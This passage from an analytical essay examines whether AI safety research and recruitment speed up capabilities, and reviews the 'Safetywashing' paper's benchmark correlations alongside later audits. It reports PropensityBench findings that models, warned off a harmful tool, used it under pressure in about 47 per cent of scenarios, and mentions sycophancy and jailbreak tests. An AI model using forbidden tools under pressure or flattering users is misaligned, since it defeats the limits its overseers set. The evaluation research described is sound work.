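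Process supervision is weak evidence that safety research speeds up AI, because OpenAI wanted models that were good at mathematics and would probably have funded this work without the safety argument. Process supervision is better evidence for the worry about dilution, since a project that aimed to improve reasoning, and measured only that, also counted as progress on alignment.

### Where recruits end up working

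Safety programmes can also advance capabilities by training people who then take capabilities jobs. In a 2026 forum discussion, a commenter cited an analysis of the careers of alumni of MATS, a safety training programme. It found that 49 per cent were working or interning on alignment or control (methods for limiting the harm a misaligned AI can do), 29 per cent were doing independent alignment research, and 1.4 per cent were working on capabilities. Even without the independent researchers, that is about 35 people in safety for each one in capabilities. Someone from MATS, using data that follow alumni over time, put the ratio at eight to one. Alumni may move towards capabilities as their careers go on, or the two counts may classify jobs differently.

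Both figures depend on what counts as a safety job. Someone who improves RLHF at an AI company could count as working on alignment, even if the main result is a better product. A participant in the same discussion objected that alignment methods that work on today's models but will fail on much more capable ones may mainly help companies advance, so the people who develop them should be counted as working on capabilities. Career surveys cannot settle this because they record what people work on, not what the work leads to.

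Averages also hide the rare recruit who has a large effect. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, to found Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces for training AI and aims to automate all work. Much of Epoch's money had come from a foundation worried about AI risk, so safety funding did support people who went on to advance capabilities. However, Epoch was not set up to train safety researchers, so the case is weak evidence of how often programmes like MATS produce such founders.

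### The recruitment arithmetic

Defenders of recruitment say it can help even if many recruits go into capabilities, because safety is a much smaller field. The commenter who cited the MATS figures illustrated this with invented numbers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sent 500 recruits to each side, the totals would become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1.

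The same reasoning gives a break-even point. Let C and S be the numbers of capabilities and safety researchers, n the number of recruits and s the share of recruits who do safety work. The ratio improves if

(C + (1 − s)n) / (S + sn) < C / S

which simplifies to s > S / (S + C). With these numbers, the ratio improves if more than 1 in 11 recruits does safety work, however many recruits there are. If 1,100 people joined and only 100 of them chose safety, the totals would be 11,000 and 1,100, and the ratio would still be 10:1. Eight MATS alumni in safety for each one in capabilities is far above the break-even point.

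But a better ratio can still come with earlier AGI. In the debate that followed ChatGPT's release, one researcher wanted safety work to avoid capability externalities. Someone, apparently Christiano (a reply mentions his early work on human feedback), estimated in response that if 10 per cent of researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities completely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 per cent. He estimated that even 10 per cent more people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3 per cent, because researchers duplicate each other's work and need scarce computing power.

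By that estimate, the 500 recruits who went into capabilities in the example, a 5 per cent increase, would speed up progress by about 1.5 per cent. If AGI were five years away, it would arrive almost a month sooner. To make up for this, the other 500 recruits would have to bring a solution to alignment forward by more than that. Increasing the number of safety researchers by half might well do so if they can work in parallel. If each step has to wait for the one before, extra people save little time, and losing a month matters more.

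The arithmetic also counts all researchers equally. MATS leaders once estimated that one additional typical MATS participant working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers, because safety has more easy problems left and much capabilities work contributes little to AGI. The MATS figure in the 2026 discussion was closer to 100, though the person who gave it thought 10 was also reasonable. At 100, recruitment would do more good than harm if more than 1 in 101 recruits worked on safety. These are guesses by people who run a recruitment programme, and they concern typical researchers. Another participant in the discussion thought recruitment had probably done more harm than good so far if it is blamed for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Others replied that it should then also get credit for the whole movement to prevent AI catastrophes.

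Christiano called the estimate of under 1 per cent rough and said the details of a particular case could overturn it. Someone replied that safety researchers have unusually valuable ideas, such as RLHF. Christiano answered that when people worried about safety had sped up AI, they had mostly done so on purpose, above all by training GPT-3. If he is right, where recruits work matters more than which safety problem they choose, because the main danger is that they will decide to build stronger models.

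### Should safety researchers work with AI companies?

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander asked why people who think AI companies may end the world remain so friendly with them. He imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which people from oil companies and Greenpeace went to the same parties and Greta Thunberg might get bored with protesting and become a coal baron. Environmentalists would find this absurd, but AI safety and capabilities researchers often work for the same company.

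Alexander nevertheless thought turning against the companies would gain little. Shaming them would most hurt those that cared about safety, and companies that cared less might take the lead. It might also lead ML researchers to see safety advocates as enemies, which would make those researchers harder to recruit. The companies also paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models.

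RLHF and process supervision support the argument for access. Nobody could have trained GPT-3 or GPT-4 with these methods without OpenAI's cooperation, whereas an environmentalist can study the climate without owning an oil rig. In return, OpenAI got better products. The argument for access justifies safety jobs at AI companies more easily than capabilities jobs. Some people recommend capabilities jobs as a way to gain skills before moving to safety, but a critic in an older forum argument doubted that most people who take these jobs ever make the move. Another participant opposed the critic's call to ostracise capabilities researchers, but wrote four years later that the critic had been closer to the truth. The participant added that both of them should have asked whether safety and capabilities research can be clearly separated.

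### Recruits in the age of AI researchers

AI now does a growing share of AI research, which makes it less obvious that the number of human researchers matters. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that in mid-August 2026, AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work for each workday of human labour in the company's research organisation. If agents multiplied every researcher's work equally, the ratio of capabilities to safety work would stay the same. But if only the 10,000 capabilities researchers had agents, and a day of an agent's work was worth a day of a person's, they would do the work of 41,000 people, and the ratio would be 41:1 instead of 10:1. The break-even share would still be 1 in 11, provided that new recruits got the same help as the others on their side. Giving safety researchers agents could then matter more than recruiting a few hundred more people to work on safety.

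OpenAI also said that people still set research priorities and judge results. That favours recruits with good judgment over those who mainly add labour. Interviews with people who lead and hire for safety organisations suggest that such judgment is already scarce, since many talented juniors are entering the field but there are too few senior researchers to supervise them.

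## What the 2024 "Safetywashing" paper measured

If a lot of safety research is really capabilities work, as process supervision may have been, the critics who fear dilution have a point, no matter who does that work. In 2024 a team based mainly at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, tested the field's benchmarks to find out how common the problem is.

### A word borrowed from environmentalists

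Companies greenwash when they misleadingly present themselves as good for the environment. In 2022 a writer on the forum LessWrong proposed "safetywashing" for the same behaviour in AI, though a commenter remembered the word from AI ethics circles in 2018. The writer's example was a new company that trained models to operate every piece of software in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

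Greenwashing doesn't have to involve lying, and it can do some good. Hotel signs that encourage guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment slightly, and some of the people who put them up care about the environment. Safetywashing can be sincere too. One commenter had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, but later concluded that their real aim had been to look like they were contributing to AI safety. Many colleagues seemed to be making the same mistake.

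### How to calculate a capabilities correlation

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues investigated which safety benchmarks mostly measure general capabilities. They took 26 chat models that anyone could download, ranging from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, and collected their scores on 12 capabilities benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with more widely spread scores didn't count for more.

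They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most from model to model. This sum is called the first principal component, and its value for each model was that model's capabilities score. It accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in the results, because models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

Finally, they compared the capabilities scores with the scores on each safety benchmark, which they reversed where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They used Spearman's correlation, which looks only at the order of the models. With *n* models, and no ties, it is

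ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Four invented models show how it works:

| Model | Capabilities score | Test P | Test Q | Test R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 40 | 70 | 90 |
| B | −1 | 60 | 90 | 91 |
| C | 1 | 55 | 60 | 92 |
| D | 4 | 75 | 80 | 93 |

Test P ranks the models in the same order as the capabilities score, except that B and C are swapped. Each is one place out, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80 per cent. On Test Q, Σd² is 10 and the correlation is zero. On Test R, the correlation is 100 per cent, even though the best model beats the worst by only three points.

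For comparison, Ren and colleagues noted that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5 per cent. Their capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other. A safety benchmark with a correlation in that range tracks capabilities about as closely as one capabilities benchmark tracks another. They counted correlations below 40 per cent as low.

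### What the team found

Around half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Language questions written to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
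| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
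| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Scores on the benchmarks at the top also rose with the amount of computing used in training, so a company could improve its scores by training a larger model and then announce the result as progress on safety. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind has done something like this with BBQ, a test of social bias. One version of BBQ has ambiguous questions that can lead a model to rely on stereotypes. In the other version, the text provides the answer, so the test is closer to reading comprehension, and its correlation is 76.8 per cent. BBQ's makers included the second version for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

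Bigger models do not get better safety scores on the benchmarks at the bottom, but those scores can still be correlated with capabilities. WMDP consists of questions about dangerous subjects, and a model gets a safer score by answering fewer of them correctly. Its strong negative correlation shows that models that know more in general also tend to know more about weapons. Ren and colleagues cited this as a reason not to assume that more capable AI is safer overall, even if it is more truthful.

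The choice of scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Suppose that one model is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time, while another is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ:

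0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

The difference comes entirely from accuracy. Among the chat models, better Brier scores on a general-knowledge exam correlated 95.5 per cent with accuracy on the same exam. Another measure, root mean square calibration error, leaves out the part of the Brier score that depends on accuracy. It would give both invented models a perfect score of zero, and its correlation with accuracy was only 20.1 per cent. The Brier score still works for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, but it misleads people who use it to compare different models.

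### Were newcomers responsible?

The results are mixed on whether mainstream recruits were turning safety research into capabilities research. If they were, the subjects they brought with them might be expected to have the highest correlations. Ren and colleagues wrote that scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully judge, was popular with researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic who belonged to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AGI, but had attracted little interest from other AI researchers. Yet GPQA and QuALITY, the two benchmarks they tested for it, had some of the highest correlations. The main benchmarks for social bias, a much more mainstream subject, had low correlations.

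Robustness, another mainstream subject, gave mixed results. Scores on older tests such as ANLI correlated with capabilities, while scores on jailbreak tests did not. Among image classifiers, accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of naturally confusing photographs, had a correlation of 97.9 per cent with accuracy on ordinary photographs, but resistance to images that an attacker had deliberately altered had a correlation of −41.8 per cent. The paper's criticism extends to earlier work by its senior author, Dan Hendrycks, who had the idea for the paper and made the main decisions about its framing. He had led the teams behind both ImageNet-A and ETHICS.

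Ren and colleagues suggested three causes of safetywashing. The first is safety by association, in which people treat a paper as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it. The second is that companies want to look responsible, and the third is that researchers describe their work as safety to win grants. The first is a complaint about people already in the field. The third fits the dilution argument best, since grants can attract people with little interest in the original problem. The team did not measure how much each cause contributes.

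The team was harsher about alignment theory, by which they meant using abstract arguments to decide which ML research will make AI safer. For most subjects, the paper sets out plausible arguments on both sides before giving the correlations. One argument, for example, is that a superintelligent system should not fall for trivial tricks, and the counterargument is that attackers will also get smarter. The team concluded that such arguments are a poor guide to the correlations and that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding ML safety research. This goes further than their evidence, because Hendrycks wrote the arguments for both sides and the team did not ask alignment theorists to predict the correlations in advance. They accepted that theory can identify dangers early, and gave corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it) as an example.

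Hendrycks also favours outreach. In a comment on an earlier paper, he wrote that more than a third of the ML research community should work on safety, and that the main discussions could not stay within the small effective altruism community. "Safetywashing" itself criticises people already in the field at least as much as newcomers, so it would be odd to cite it as a case against recruiting ML researchers.

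Ren and colleagues examined benchmarks at one moment, without counting how much research used each one or how the mix had changed, so their results also do not measure dilution. A bias benchmark can correlate weakly with capabilities and still have nothing to do with losing control of AGI. Someone like Yudkowsky could accept every correlation in the paper and still think that most of the benchmarks with low correlations test the wrong thing.

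### Would other models give the same results?

A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's summary of the paper, objected that the correlations describe the history of AI more than the benchmarks. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers may have given them more safety training. That could produce a positive correlation even if capabilities did nothing for safety. If developers start removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, WMDP's correlation could turn positive. Someone could also deliberately get a low correlation by choosing which models to test.

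One author agreed that the correlations are not causal and might not hold for later models, but considered them a practical way to start working out which safety problems will remain as AI improves. Training can change the correlations substantially. In the team's data on one set of jailbreaks, the correlation was −31.4 per cent for chat models but −79.2 per cent for base models, which have not had the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

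A later audit strengthens the objection. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model labels 571 records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Across the first nine models, the share of safe records a model labelled correctly had a correlation of 85 per cent with its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. With 20 models, the correlation fell to 16 per cent. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, so their results are probably more stable than the audit's early figure, but those models were all from one generation of downloadable models.

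R-Judge also has the same problem as the Brier score. Its official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. It gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 76 per cent between F1 and MMLU on the same 20 models. Because 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score

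2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

That would beat five of the 21 models with usable results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The audit's benchmarks also ranked the models' safety differently, so a company could choose the benchmark that favoured its own model. This would also be safetywashing, and measuring a benchmark's correlation with capabilities would not reveal it.

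Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, tested models' behavior rather than their knowledge. They gave each of 12 models a task, a safe tool and a harmful tool, and warned it not to use the harmful one. The safe tool always returned an error. A series of messages then put the model under growing pressure, such as an approaching deadline or mounting financial losses. The 5,874 scenarios covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves.

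When asked, the models said more than 99 per cent of the time that they were not allowed to use the harmful tool. Under pressure they used it in 46.9 per cent of scenarios on average, ranging from 10.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3 to 79 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results had a correlation of only about 10 per cent with the models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Sehwag and colleagues concluded that how safely a model acts is largely separate from how capable it is. This fits a pattern that Ren and colleagues had noticed but warned against relying on. Scores on ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, rose with capabilities, while scores on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, which measure behaviour, did not.

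With only 12 models, however, a true correlation of 50 per cent could easily produce a result near zero. Researchers have also used LMArena's votes to measure both capabilities and alignment. Sehwag and colleagues used them to measure capabilities, but Ren and colleagues had tested an earlier version of LMArena as an alignment benchmark and found a capabilities correlation of 62.1 per cent.

Small changes in how researchers run a test can affect safety scores too. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found that switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Automated judges can also mistake incompetence for danger. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained small models on tasks with one-word or one-letter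 answers. Some of the models then replied to dangerous requests with a single meaningless letter, and the judge labelled many of these replies unsafe. Such errors could make a safety benchmark's scores correlate with capabilities even if the property it was meant to test did not.

### What a high or low correlation means

Another commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* argued that the slope matters more than the correlation, because a company can only boast about a score that rises a lot as models improve. Test R in the invented example has a perfect correlation, but nobody would advertise a rise from 92 to 93. A new safety method that raised a model's score from 92 to 99 would stand out. One of the authors largely agreed, explaining that the team had concentrated on correlations to have one standard measure for every benchmark. The author thought the team could have explained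 the point about slope better.

Ren and colleagues acknowledged that a benchmark can have a low correlation and still be bad. A test that gave out random scores would usually have a correlation near zero. A safety property can also be important even if its benchmark has a high correlation. They advised leaving such properties to capabilities researchers, because those properties will improve anyway, and working on problems that bigger models will not solve. They expected this to matter most if AI begins to automate AI research, when safety researchers may have little computing power to spare. But they said a benchmark might correlate highly because it fails to capture the dangerous cases. In that case, following the advice would mean abandoning an unsolved problem.

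A high correlation can be a sign of success. The team's ideal was a training method that makes as many safety properties as possible improve along with capabilities. If someone found one, the benchmarks for those properties would start to correlate strongly with capabilities, as capabilities tests do.

A different objection to the results for scalable oversight is that a test bed for safety methods need not measure safety itself. GPQA's creators wanted questions hard enough for studying how people can get truthful answers from an AI that knows more than they do. Suppose that non-experts answer half of the questions correctly with an AI model's help, and 70 per cent when two copies of the model debate the answer in front of them. The debate has improved oversight without making the model more capable, so GPQA's correlation with capabilities is irrelevant to that experiment.

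Ren and colleagues replied to this kind of argument that researchers do not stick to such careful uses. Once a benchmark becomes popular, they argued, people are tempted to raise the score the easiest way, by using a better model. In image recognition, for example, they said early researchers adjusted robustness scores for a model's general accuracy, but later ones stopped. Ren and colleagues also said that people increasingly used "scalable oversight" to mean feedback on a model's reasoning steps and better results in mathematics, which matches the history of process supervision. Their criticism is persuasive when someone cites a higher GPQA score as progress on safety, but not when researchers keep the model the same and compare ways of supervising it.

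### Proposed remedies

Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone publishing a safety benchmark report its capabilities correlation, and that designers look for properties that do not improve with capabilities. They also asked companies not to claim that a model is safer unless they have made differential safety progress. Reporting a correlation takes little work, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the report should also list the models and the scoring rule, and that someone should recalculate the correlation as new models appear.

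Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika had earlier proposed a remedy based on explanation instead of statistics. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) introduced X-risk sheets, questionnaires for researchers who claim that their work reduces existential risk. The researchers would explain how it does so and give evidence that they are not just advancing capabilities.

A critic on LessWrong compared the sheets to the ethics forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline, after deciding what to do. Almost any AI paper can be connected to existential risk if the argument is abstract enough. The critic's example was a completed sheet that defended research on AI forecasting because better forecasts would help political leaders. The critic had spent about two years on a platform for forecasting AI, then left because it did not seem to matter for alignment. The critic feared that if the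 sheets became common, they would increase safetywashing, because researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say something.

A colleague of Hendrycks replied that researchers already make such claims to funders in conversation, where nobody else can check them. A sheet puts the claim in writing, so critics can attack it. The colleague would require sheets only for papers that claim to be about AI safety or whose authors want safety funding. This partly answers the worry about pressure. But the sheets still depend on reviewers who know enough to reject a bad argument, and Yudkowsky's complaint was that funders lack that ability.

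The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research* page gives a simpler rule, which is that the organisation does not pursue research that improves safety by improving a model's general capabilities. This would rule out a project that made a model more truthful only by teaching it more facts, but allow one that taught it to admit what it does not know. But researchers would often have to apply the rule before they had results, and Ren and colleagues found that it is hard to tell in advance which safety benchmarks will correlate with capabilities.
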